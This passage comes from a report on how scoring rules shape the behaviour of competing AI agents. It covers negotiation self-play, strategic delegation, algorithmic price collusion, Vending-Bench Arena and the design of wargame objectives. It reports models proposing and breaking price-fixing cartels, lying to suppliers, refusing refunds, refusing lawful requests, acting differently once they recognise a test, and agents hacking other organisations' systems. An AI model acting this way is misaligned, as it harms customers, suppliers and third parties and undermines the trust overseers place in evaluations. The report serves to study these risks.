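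Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, came closer to answering the question by varying the scoring rule. In their game, two players divide books, hats and balls that they value differently, and neither scores if they fail to agree. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 with the weight on the other player's points, w, set to 0, +1 or −1. After each of up to ten rounds of 500 games, they fine-tuned the model on the more successful dialogues.

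| Weight on the other player's points | Agreements with itself | Agreements with people |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 6.8% → 96.4% | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| w = +1 | 6.8% → 91.0% | 32.7% → 64.0% |

At w = −1, the model got better at reaching agreements with itself but routinely failed to reach them with people, and it did not improve against GPT-4. Refusing deals may have been correct under that score rather than a sign of learned hostility, because a player who cares only about the margin should reject any deal that leaves it behind. Liao and colleagues also think the model had adapted too closely to playing itself. They report how each model did under the score it was trained on. The test described above would have required letting the margin-trained model bargain for its own points and comparing it with the model trained at w = 0.

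He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, looked for a change in behaviour outside the games. They trained Qwen3 models on Werewolves and two similar games, where a hidden side must deceive a majority that is trying to find it. Apart from a penalty for invalid answers, the reward depended only on which side won. One might expect this training to make a model lie habitually, especially since the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate on the hidden side rose from 46% to 74% against Gemma 3, the opponent it had trained against.

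The researchers then put the model in conversations where an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news. The rate of falsification fell with training from 62% to 47%, perhaps because the majority side wins by sharing information and checking claims, and the trained models did more of both. A game that rewarded only deception might have had a different effect.

The gains in skill also varied between training runs. The model's win rate on three hidden-role games it had not trained on rose from 39% to 54%, but a second training run ended at 38%. Yu and Li (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found that rewarding only wins and losses does not reliably teach such games. Aggression, like skill, may carry over to new games after one training run but not after another.

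### Trained habits and new partners

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) changed the partner while keeping the game the same. In the game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and neither knows at first which value is theirs. They exchange messages, and then each claims some of the coins. If both claim all ten, they get five each.

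The researchers trained copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters in three ways. Rewarding each agent for its own points made it claim everything, and rewarding it for the pair's total taught it to leave the coins to whoever valued them more. The third method, Advantage Alignment, adds a term that favours actions good for the partner when the agent has recently done well, and actions bad for the partner when it has done badly. The average points per round were:

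| Training | With its own kind | Against an agent trained on its own points |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Total points | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

The agents trained on total points stayed generous in games where generosity no longer benefited them. They could see what their greedy partner had claimed in each round, yet they ended up with 10 points less than a greedy agent would have had in their place. Lerer and Peysakhovich's unconditional cooperators had the same problem in Coins. The agents trained on total points started from a language model with a broad knowledge of human behaviour, but this did not prevent the problem.

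Agents trained with Advantage Alignment mostly adapted. In one game, an agent responded to a greedy claim by making one itself, then went back to sharing once its partner did. An agent can thus carry over a conditional rule from training that looks aggressive with one partner and peaceful with another. However, two of the method's eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a model from another family broke down. The experiments also had only two players, and greed meant claiming coins, not attacking anyone.

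### Behaviour that changes at once

Models can also change their behaviour without further training. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes matches between four models of different sizes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the three larger ones always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. When any of them met the smallest, which usually defected, both players ended up defecting. Results from only one of these pairings would therefore give a very misleading picture of the larger models' disposition. Each pairing had only ten repetitions per condition, and both patterns were weaker when the models reasoned step by step before choosing.

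Some models keep cooperating after the incentive to do so has gone. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's most advanced models still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round of games with a known end, where a purely selfish player would defect. The newest Google models cooperated until their partner could no longer punish them, then always defected. Affonso attributes such differences to training, which is plausible because every model played under the same rules. But comparing finished models can't show which part of the training was responsible.

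*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open models at three stages of training: after learning to predict text, after imitating good answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 40 rounds of visible history and the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, average cooperation fell from 54% at the first stage to 16% at the second and 12% at the third. Training as an assistant can therefore change how a model plays games that it may never have trained on. However, the 54% may not reflect much preference for cooperation, because it hardly varied with the payoffs and is close to what random choice would produce.

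They also gave models identical records of past play and changed only the instructions, which described the current round either as the last or as 99% likely to be followed by another. In a game about sharing a limited resource, expecting another round increased the models' restraint by 6 percentage points at the first stage of training and 25 at the third, so later training had made them more responsive to the current rule. In a game about contributing to a common pool, the same change made almost no difference on average.

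In the pool game, the models also seemed to react out of habit to how others had behaved. In a final round, keeping one's money always pays more, whatever the others did before. Yet even when the instructions said that the round was the last, showing the models the record of past play lowered contributions by 16 points at the second stage and 12 at the third. The size of this effect varied so much between model families that the averages are a poor guide to any particular model.

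## When owners choose the objectives of competing agents

In most of the experiments so far, one researcher chose the scoring rule for all the players, but companies that use AI agents to set prices or negotiate each choose their own agent's objective. The best objective for one company depends on what its rivals choose, so the choice is a move in a game between the owners. An owner who cares only about profit may earn more by giving its agent an objective other than maximizing profit.

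### Paying an agent to sell too much

Economists call this strategic delegation. Fanti, Gori and Sodini's *The bargaining-sales-delegation game* traces the theory to papers by Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987) about owners who hire managers to run their firms.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 10 minus the total number of units sold. Each firm's agent chooses how much to produce to maximise the firm's profit plus a bonus b for every unit the firm sells. If the agent is software, the bonus exists only in its objective and costs the owner nothing.

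Agent 1 produces q₁ units and agent 2 produces q₂, so agent 1 maximises q₁ × (10 − q₁ − q₂ + b₁). Its best output is (10 + b₁ − q₂)/2, which means that it cuts its own output by half a unit for every extra unit the other agent produces. When both agents choose their best output, agent 1 produces (10 + 2b₁ − b₂)/3 units. The results for three pairs of bonuses are:

| Bonuses | Units sold | Price minus cost | Owners' profits |
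|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 3.33 and 3.33 | 3.33 | 11.11 and 11.11 |
| 2.5 and 0 | 5 and 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 and 6.25 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 2 | 8 and 8 |

Without bonuses, each owner earns 11.11. If only owner 1 sets a bonus of 2.5, its agent produces so much that the price drops and owner 2's agent cuts back. Owner 1 then earns 12.5 and owner 2 earns 6.25.

Owner 2 can do the same. An owner's best bonus is (10 − b)/4, where b is the rival's bonus, so both owners settle on a bonus of 2. Each then earns 8, which is less than if neither had used a bonus, but an owner who drops the bonus alone earns only 7.11, so the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma. Although neither owner wants to harm the other, their agents produce as much as they would if they gave the rival's profit a weight of −1/2, which is close to relative scoring.

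In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) also conclude that when firms compete on quantity, owners reward managers for production beyond what it adds to profit. This extra reward is smaller when owners are unsure about their costs in advance, and larger when the two firms' costs tend to move together.

In the model by Fanti and colleagues, managers bargain with owners over their contracts. This can remove the dilemma because neither owner ends up rewarding sales. An AI agent normally has no say in its objective, so this remedy doesn't obviously apply.

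### When firms compete on price

The incentive reverses if the firms set prices and sell similar but not identical products. Suppose each firm sells 10 units when prices are equal and loses one sale to its rival for every 1 it charges above its rival's price. Agents that maximise profit both charge 10 above cost, and each owner earns 100.

Now owner 1 subtracts 7.5 per unit sold from its agent's objective. The agent cares less about losing customers and raises its price to 15 above cost. The rival's agent follows, though only to 12.5. Owner 1 sells fewer units but earns 112.5, and owner 2 earns 156.25 without having done anything. If both owners choose their best penalty, which is 10, both agents charge 20 above cost and each owner earns 200. (Total sales never fall in this example, which exaggerates the gain, because real customers buy less when every price goes up.)

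Whether an owner wants an aggressive agent depends on how the rival responds. Owners want aggressive agents when firms compete on output, because a firm that expands makes its rival cut back. Under price competition, a price cut leads the rival to cut its price too, so owners want less aggressive agents. Fershtman and Judd find that owners in this case reward managers for less than the full profit from their sales.

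The same reasoning applies outside markets. An owner gains from an agent that refuses reasonable offers if opponents back down when they face a tough negotiator, but is better off with a conciliatory agent if opponents get tough in return.

### Objectives that spread by success

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, generalise this well beyond duopolies. They show that in almost every game, a player gains from some distortion of its objective, because the distortion changes how opponents play. Evolution, or any other process that favours players with higher payoffs, therefore won't produce a population that simply maximises payoffs.

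The first duopoly shows how such a process could work if many owners meet in pairs and copy whichever objective earns the most. If nobody uses a bonus, a newcomer with a bonus of 2 earns 12.44 while the others earn 11.11, so the bonus spreads. Once everyone has it, they all earn 8, and an owner who gives it up earns even less. Developers who keep the agents that made the most money last year could end up there by trial and error, without understanding the theory.

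Unlike the evolution of spite described earlier, this process also works in large populations, because a player benefits when its opponent sees what kind of player it faces and gives way.

### Can rivals see an AI agent's objective?

A distorted objective helps its owner only if the rival knows about it and believes it will last. Suppose owner 1 secretly sets a bonus of 2.5. The other agent expects an ordinary rival and keeps producing 3.33 units. Agent 1 produces 4.58, the price falls, and owner 1 earns 9.55 instead of the 11.11 it would have earned without the bonus.

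The objective also has to be hard to change. Once the rival has cut its output to 2.5 units, owner 1 would like to remove the bonus, because its agent would then produce 3.75 units and earn 14.06 instead of 12.5. A rival that foresees this has no reason to cut its output.

Outsiders can't read the instructions in a prompt, and the owner can rewrite them in a minute. Firms also have a legal reason for secrecy. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites a prominent law firm's advice to disclose nothing publicly about pricing algorithms, because regulators could see disclosure as a form of tacit collusion.

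Tendencies that come from a model's training are easier to observe and harder to change. Many companies use the same few models, anyone can test them, and a customer can't quickly retrain them. A company that announced which model negotiates for it would reveal something about how its negotiator tends to behave, though the prompt could override those tendencies. Rivals that meet repeatedly can also infer an agent's objective from its behaviour. Heifetz and colleagues found that distorted objectives can survive even when opponents observe them imperfectly, so partial visibility may be enough. None of the market experiments below measures how much rivals can learn about one another's AI agents.

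### Safe Pareto improvements

Owners may also regret what their agents do to each other even when the agents have exactly the objectives the owners intended. As a remedy, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, propose a kind of Pareto improvement, which makes at least one player better off and none worse off. It is "safe" because the owners can be sure of the improvement without predicting how their agents will play.

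Such predictions are difficult when a game has several equilibria. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or each receive $5. The better choice depends on which equilibrium they would reach in Chicken.

In a dispute with the Chicken payoffs from earlier, two agents can each insist or give way. If both give way, each owner gets 3. If only one insists, its owner gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they fight and each owner gets 0. The owners could arrange for an arbitrator to step in whenever both agents insist, so that each owner gets 2 instead of 0.

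If the owners tell their agents about the arbitrator, the plan may backfire. The arbitrator makes a fight less harmful, so the agents become more willing to fight. Insisting now brings 4 instead of 3 if the other agent gives way, and 2 instead of 1 if it insists. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and both owners always end up with 2. Owners whose agents would otherwise have given way to each other lose 1 each.

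In the safe version, the owners hire the arbitrator but have their agents keep treating a clash as worth 0. This leaves the agents' incentives unchanged, so they should play as before. If each agent would have insisted half the time, which is an equilibrium of Chicken, they clash in a quarter of games, and each owner's average payoff rises from 2 to 2.5. If the agents would never have clashed, the owners' payoffs stay the same.

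The guarantee depends on assumptions about the agents. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) makes the important assumption that agents play two games in the same way if the games have the same structure and neither contains an action that is always worse than another. That seems reasonable for a program that is given only a payoff table, but a language model that reads about the arbitrator might realise that a clash is less bad than it seemed.

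Owners can also cheat. If owner 1 secretly tells its agent the true value of a clash, that agent always insists. The other agent, which still treats a clash as worth 0, gives way if it expects this, and owner 1 gets 4. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* therefore studies commitments that others can verify afterwards. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead has each owner submit a program that can respond to the other owner's program. If the programs' default actions would be wasteful and both programs are set to renegotiate, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. A program that doesn't renegotiate gets the default result.

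### The buyers' side

A Pareto improvement counts only the players in the game. When the players are sellers, anything that ends a costly fight between them may come at the expense of their customers. In the first duopoly, buyers' gain (the most they would have paid, minus what they did pay) is half the square of total output:

| | Total output | Sellers' combined profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
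| Each agent loses 2.5 per unit sold | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| No bonuses | 6.67 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| Each agent gains 2 per unit sold | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 |

The race to give agents aggressive objectives lowers the sellers' total profit by 6.2 but raises the buyers' gain by 9.8. If both owners instead agree to penalise sales, the sellers earn a monopoly's profit and the buyers' gain falls by nearly half. The most peaceful market is therefore the worst overall. This report treats undercutting a rival as ordinary competition, not aggression, but an owner who tells an agent only to avoid conflict could suppress both.

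### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that agents can reach such a peace without being instructed to. Q-learning agents repeatedly set prices for competing firms. They could not communicate, but after long training they charged more than the competitive price. According to Fish and colleagues, who studied the same market, the learned strategies resembled rewards and punishments. An agent answered a price cut by cutting its own price, then raised it back over several periods.

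Calvano and colleagues also found that the extra profit tended to shrink when the agents gave less weight to the future. The argument about patience in repeated games predicts this. With the demand formula for this market, scaled to 100 potential customers and a unit cost of 1, each of two firms earns about 22.3 per period at competitive prices and 33.7 if both charge what a monopolist would. A firm that undercuts a monopoly price earns about 41.2 until its rival reacts. If the rival then returns to competitive prices forever, keeping the price high is worthwhile when

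γ ≥ (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.4.

Agents must be more patient for a punishment to deter them if it fades after a few periods. In Gathering, patient agents attacked more because they faced no lasting retaliation. These pricing agents could see past prices and respond to them, so patience helped them avoid price wars, which left customers paying higher prices.

Fish and colleagues point out that such agents are hard to use in practice because they need long and costly training and competitors can exploit them. Language models avoid the first problem because they are already trained.

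### How wording moves prices

Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, and it could leave notes for itself. The instructions didn't suggest cooperating, punishing price cuts or avoiding price wars, and the agents didn't know that their competitor was an AI.

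Both versions of the instructions made the user's long-run profit the top priority. The first repeated that the agent should not do anything that undermined profitability. The second encouraged the agent to try "risky or aggressive options" and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. The researchers ran 21 simulations with each version.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The first produced markedly higher prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge, and combined profits close to a monopoly's. When the researchers asked agents given the first version whether lower prices sell more, they consistently answered that they do. The second version therefore had its effect by drawing attention to this fact or by encouraging risk, not by giving the agents new information.

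The agents' notes suggest a reason. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of these expressed a wish to avoid one, and about 60% came from agents given the first wording. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers reset simulations to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the models' explanations in the nuclear crisis games, because the researchers changed the reasoning and observed a different action.

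The main results also held for GPT-5.2 and when the instructions told the agents to discount the future. The result with discounting is surprising given the Q-learning results. A language model trained on text about price wars may avoid them because of that training, whether or not the discounting in its instructions justifies it.

The second wording resembles a small bonus for sales, while the first is closer to rewarding profit alone. Under delegation theory, owners in this market should choose the first because the firms compete on price. But both firms in the main experiment had the same wording, so the results don't show what an owner would earn by using the gentle instructions against a rival with the aggressive ones.

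Language models that choose how much to sell can also find ways to avoid competing. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that sold several products divided the market between themselves.

### Vending-Bench Arena

*Vending-Bench 2* is a more open-ended test from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that has AI models run simulated and real businesses. A model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and handling complaints. Its instructions state that the only measure of success is its bank balance at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score.

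The instructions therefore give no weight to rivals' results, unlike the reward El and Zou used to train models to win customers from a competitor. A model can raise its balance by taking a rival's customers or by agreeing with the rival to keep prices high.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed to competing models that nobody sell drinks below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when they agreed, according to Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report. The models were buying the drinks at $1.50. Suppose customers buy 30 drinks a day and always choose the cheapest machine. Three sellers charging $2.15 would each make 10 × $0.65 = $6.50 a day, but a seller who alone charges $2.14 would make 30 × $0.64 = $19.20. The advantage lasts only until the others match the price.

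Claude Opus 5 soon broke the agreement, and Sol asked the simulated management to punish it. Management never stepped in, whatever the models reported, according to Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*. The models therefore faced no penalty for price-fixing and could enforce a deal only by retaliating. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all its games, compared with two for the GPT model and one for the third competitor, Kimi K3. Opus 5 had noted that price-fixing might violate American antitrust law, but it later proposed price floors and a division of products.

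Different models have handled the same kind of objective very differently:

| Round in 2026 | Models | Agreements on prices |
|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 proposed them; Opus 4.8 accepted; GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined them in all six games |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

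The June results come from *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the September ones from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In the September games, the latest published round, Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time. The goal of a high balance evidently doesn't determine whether a model colludes, and even successive models from one developer can differ.

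Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and also earned less. Training is a plausible cause. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs linked the lower earnings to Anthropic's removal of part of the training meant to develop business skills. That change could explain the lower earnings without explaining why Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels.

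Agents in the September games made money with honest pricing. Over four games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930, for a combined average of about $26,600. In July, according to TechFeed, the three competitors finished with about $7,400, $7,000 and $3,200, for a total of $17,600. The models were different, so this doesn't show that collusion failed to pay, but sellers in this market can clearly do well without it.

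The September models still looked for money elsewhere, and all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also refused refunds to customers. Less conflict between the competitors thus didn't mean that everyone else was better off. Suppliers and customers affect the models' score only as sources of income and expense.

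Some models also recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked 12th in the version without competitors, remembered the paper on the benchmark. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps, placed only small orders and bargained weakly. A model that thinks it is taking an exam may refuse to collude because it expects to be checked, so the September results may be weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real market. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* avoids part of this problem by having models compete to earn the most from real businesses. One of the businesses listed, a same-day printer of funeral programmes, has made two sales and lost $503.

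## Setting objectives for agents outside games

Owners can also choose objectives for agents that advise governments or negotiate for them. The experiments described so far suggest several ways to make such agents less aggressive. But games differ from real decisions in ways that can make an agent look either more or less dangerous than it is.

### What games leave out

League and Dawson, who defend wargaming with AI, concede that wargaming gives players a strong bias towards action that runs contrary to reality. In a real crisis, a government can do nothing for weeks, trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another, or take the dispute to court. A game with a fixed menu of actions allows these moves only if its designer thought of them. Most games also end by declaring a winner, and players can't leave before then. These features probably make agents more aggressive in games than they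 would be elsewhere.

However, an agent that isn't limited to a fixed list of actions can do harmful things that nobody thought to list. In Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026), the legal scholar Deven Desai points to AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked into other organisations' systems in 2026. Desai argues that this is unsurprising, because software with a fixed goal and no stated limits will try every option that might achieve the goal.

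Models and people may also understand winning differently. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shall We Play a Game?*, a review of 100 studies of AI in wargames, that serious wargames exist to produce insight. Cohen (2026) adds in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that human players weigh their own interests against survival and a general need for stability, while a language model tries to achieve the goals it is given. A model that pursues victory whatever the consequences, and wins, may therefore have followed its instructions better than the human players did.

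According to *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a model that recognises a test might behave more safely because of its safety training, or with less restraint because nothing real is at stake. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured the effect of telling models outright that they were being tested. Twenty models rated, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to order a full-scale war to change another government's policy. Chupilkin varied five forecasts, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and added one sentence to half of the prompts: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

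| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Average willingness to start the war | 20.7 | 7.3 |
| Models influenced most by the chance of success | 17 | 8 |
| Models influenced most by civilian victims | 3 | 12 |

Every model became less willing to start the war when the prompt announced a test. Civilian victims moved up the ranking of factors mainly because the chance of success and domestic support lost influence, and the weight on civilians showed no clear overall increase. A developer who ran only the announced test would misjudge both how warlike a model was and what its decisions depended on. The version without the announcement isn't a reliable guide to real behaviour either, since a short prompt with five forecasts doesn't much resemble a government's decision.

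### The dispute over AI wargames

Critics and defenders of AI wargames partly disagree about what the games are for. Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between language models as wargames, because the purpose of wargames is to study human judgement under pressure. They would rather use models to write scenarios, help human players anticipate an adversary and analyse transcripts afterwards.

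League and Dawson accept that games between models reveal little about how people would fight. But they expect teams of people and AI systems to make more of the decisions in future, so the AI's advice is worth studying in its own right. Payne defends his crisis simulations on the same grounds. He writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, also wants to find out where AI could dangerously influence human choices.

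For someone about to deploy an agent, the defenders have the better argument, because the owner needs to know how the agent behaves. Whether the games should guide policy is a separate question. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame involving language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, backed by evidence that outsiders can check.

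Matlin names five ways such games can fail. The examples here illustrate what each might look like:

- Decision laundering: officials present a choice they had already made as the result of a game.
- Adjudication opacity: nobody can trace why the model acting as referee ruled as it did.
- Role collapse: a model playing a hostile general slips back into being a helpful assistant.
- Escalation-through-adjudication: the referee's rulings make a conflict worse although the players were restrained.
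- Failure of strategic imagination: the models overlook moves that a real adversary would make.

The two failures of adjudication affect scoring. In a free-form game, the referee decides whether a bold move works, so a referee that favours boldness changes the incentives even if the written objective stays the same. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes applying the practices of traditional wargame referees to AI judges.

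Matlin's demand is strict, because human wargames inform policy without any such case. League and Dawson think AI players should have to match human players, not be perfect. But they also explain that AI players need more checking because every copy of a model has the same biases, whereas different people have different ones. Repeating a game a thousand times with the same model can therefore produce a precise but wrong answer. Matlin would use open-ended wargames to stress-test the agents that influence decisions, and the rest of this section takes that approach.

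### A target and a cap

Imagine that a government gives an AI agent the instruction "resolve the dispute on our terms", much like the objective that preceded nuclear use in League and Dawson's wargame. The dispute is over a fishing ground that yields 100 units a year. The government's fleet catches 40, a neighbour's fleet also catches 40, and a third country's catches 20. The government's fleet needs 50 to stay in business. (All the figures are invented, and the agent recommends whatever has the highest expected score.)

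The instruction doesn't define how much is enough. One way to fill the gap is with a comparison, such as "get as far ahead of the neighbour as you can". An operation that reduces the government's catch by 2 units and the neighbour's by 10 would then raise the score by 8. If the agent instead has a target of 50 for the government's own catch, the same operation only moves the catch further from the target.

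A target can make an agent reckless if a near miss scores the same as complete failure. Suppose an agent advises a government whose neighbour offers a deal worth 48. A blockade has a 40% chance of securing 55 and otherwise leaves the government with 30. If the agent gets credit only for reaching 50, it recommends the blockade, because the deal is certain to fall short. Giving partial credit for every unit up to 50 fixes this, because the deal then scores 48 and the blockade has an expected score of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 38.

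This rule also caps the score, since a catch of 55 counts as only 50. Once the agent has reached 50, it has no reason to take more from the neighbour. An owner might object that the cap also removes the agent's reason to pursue harmless gains, such as buying unused fishing rights that the neighbour wants to sell. The agent can report such opportunities and leave the decision to the owner.

A capped agent may still fight to make sure of its score, and this is harder to prevent. If it has a 97% chance of keeping 50 points and would otherwise get 40, its expected score is 49.7. Sending warships might raise the chance to 99% and the expected score to 49.9, so the agent recommends sending them. GPT-5.2 reasoned in a similar way when it launched needless nuclear strikes in Touchent's game. The owner could specify that 95% certainty is enough, but deducting points for sending warships is more direct.

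### A price on harm

Third parties are easy to forget when setting an agent's objective, because the dispute isn't about them. Seizing foreign boats might raise the government's catch from 40 units to 46, while the neighbour loses 4 units and a third country loses 5. If the agent gains a point for each unit the government gains and loses a point for each unit the neighbour loses, the seizure scores 6 − 4 = +2 and the agent recommends it. If the third country's losses count too, the seizure scores 6 − 4 − 5 = −3.

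Officials may have selfish reasons to want their own adviser to count a rival's losses, though some would question the idea. They may fear retaliation or need to deal with the same neighbour next year. The law may also require it.

Whenever one fleet catches more, another catches less. If every lost unit counted as harm, a negotiated increase in catch from 40 to 50 units would score 10 − 10 = 0, and the agent would have no reason to negotiate. The penalty for harm should therefore cover losses from force, seizure and threats, but not losses that another country accepts in a freely made agreement.

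Penalizing harm also requires someone to estimate it. *WARBENCH* (2026), which tested nine models on 136 historical scenarios, found a significant number of violations of the law of war. Performance collapsed when the researchers degraded 40% of the information. Chupilkin's models took civilian victims into account without being told to. But when no test was mentioned, a high chance of success shifted their ratings by 1.14 standard deviations, while high civilian casualties shifted them by only 0.81. An agent that estimates its own penalties can raise its score by underestimating them, so people or a separate system should make the estimate. For the worst acts, a ban is safer than a penalty, because a large enough gain would outweigh any penalty.

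### Stopping short of victory

Partial credit makes a deal at 48 score higher than a blockade, but the agent may never consider leaving the dispute unresolved. In Payne's simulations, no model chose a concession. The owner can therefore list acceptable outcomes, such as an agreement, arbitration or the current division of the catch.

A neighbour that learned of this list might offer only the least the government would accept. An agent that only advises can keep the list confidential fairly easily, but one that negotiates might reveal it. Cohen sees very little evidence that a model in a wargame would keep a secret when someone prompts it to reveal one. The owner could leave the true minimum out of the instructions and have the agent refer any offer below 45 to the government. A leak would then reveal the threshold of 45 but not the lowest offer the government would accept.

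The owner should also review the agent's work from time to time instead of setting a final date, which can encourage last-minute attacks. If negotiators need a deadline to win concessions, it can apply to an offer instead of to the agent's success. If an offer expires on 1 June, the present division continues after that date.

Reviews can act as small deadlines if the agent knows when they will happen and expects the owner to look only at the latest catch. Holding reviews at irregular times helps, and so does judging how the agent got its results. Removing the final date also has a drawback, because a seizure with lasting benefits is worth more to an agent that looks further ahead. This change should therefore be combined with the penalty for harm and a credible prospect of retaliation.

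### Retaliation in proportion

An agent that never retaliates is easy to exploit, as GPT-4 was in Welfare Diplomacy. Letting it retaliate in proportion addresses this, but two sides that both think they are replying in proportion can still escalate. If each overestimates the harm it has suffered by 25% and inflicts that much in return, an initial harm of 10 grows to about 24 after four replies. If each inflicts only 70% of its estimate, each reply is 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.875 times as large as the one before, and the harm shrinks to about 6.

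Weaker retaliation also deters less. If the attacker loses only 70% of what the victim actually lost, a neighbour that gains 6 by causing a loss of 8 still comes out ahead, because it loses only 5.6 in return. The owner has to balance the risk of a spiral against the risk of inviting attacks. Announcing the retaliation in advance may not help much. In Payne's crisis simulations, as Jensen and colleagues summarise them, a threat was more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield.

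Models are also not very good at judging what is proportionate. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark based on military doctrine, found them fairly reliable at spotting facts such as signs of hostile intent, but worse at applying proportionality under uncertainty. Some invented rules to justify their answers, and others refused lawful requests. It would be sensible for the agent to report the attack and suggest replies, and for a person to decide how strong the reply should be.

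### The rewritten instruction

With all these changes, "resolve the dispute on our terms" becomes:

| New wording | Purpose | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Seek a yearly catch of 50 units. Every unit up to 50 counts and none above it. Report other opportunities to us." | Gives no reason to weaken the neighbour for its own sake or to gamble on the last few units | The agent treats 50 as a minimum that it has to reach |
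| "Subtract our estimates of the losses that force, seizure or threats would cause to anyone, including third countries. Never recommend an attack on a crewed vessel." | Makes attacks costly and rules out the worst | The agent calls a threat a "warning" and never asks for an estimate |
| "An agreement, arbitration or leaving the dispute open is acceptable. Refer any offer below 45 to us." | Provides alternatives to force | The agent leaves the dispute open because that takes the least effort |
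| "There is no final date. We will review your work at irregular intervals." | Removes the reason for a last-minute attack | The neighbour stalls while its fleet depletes the fish |
| "If the neighbour uses force, suggest reversible replies that do less harm than it did. We will decide, and the reply ends when the attacks end." | Protects against exploitation and limits escalation | The agent mistakes an accident for an attack |

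The agent may also follow the text inconsistently. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) compared language models' choices in cybersecurity tasks with a mathematically defined objective. The models often came close to optimising it but did not do so reliably, and small changes in framing could alter their behaviour significantly. A study presented by MATS, an AI safety research programme, found that different model families responded in opposite ways to identical instructions to be rational. An instruction that makes one model less aggressive could make another more aggressive, so the owner needs to test the wording again after changing models.

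Limits enforced outside an agent's written objective are more dependable than limits stated in it. An agent with no access to the navy's communications can't order a blockade, however it interprets its objective.

### Does restraint lose?

One objection to restraint is that a restrained agent will lose to an unrestrained one, as the agents that cooperated unconditionally did in Coins, Trust-and-Split and Welfare Diplomacy.

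A restrained agent can lose to aggressive opponents and still do better overall than an unrestrained one. Suppose it scores 2 points more than the unrestrained agent with each cooperative partner and 3 points less with each aggressor. It comes out ahead as long as fewer than 40% of its partners are aggressors. If it retaliates and so cuts the loss to 1 point, it comes out ahead as long as fewer than two thirds are.

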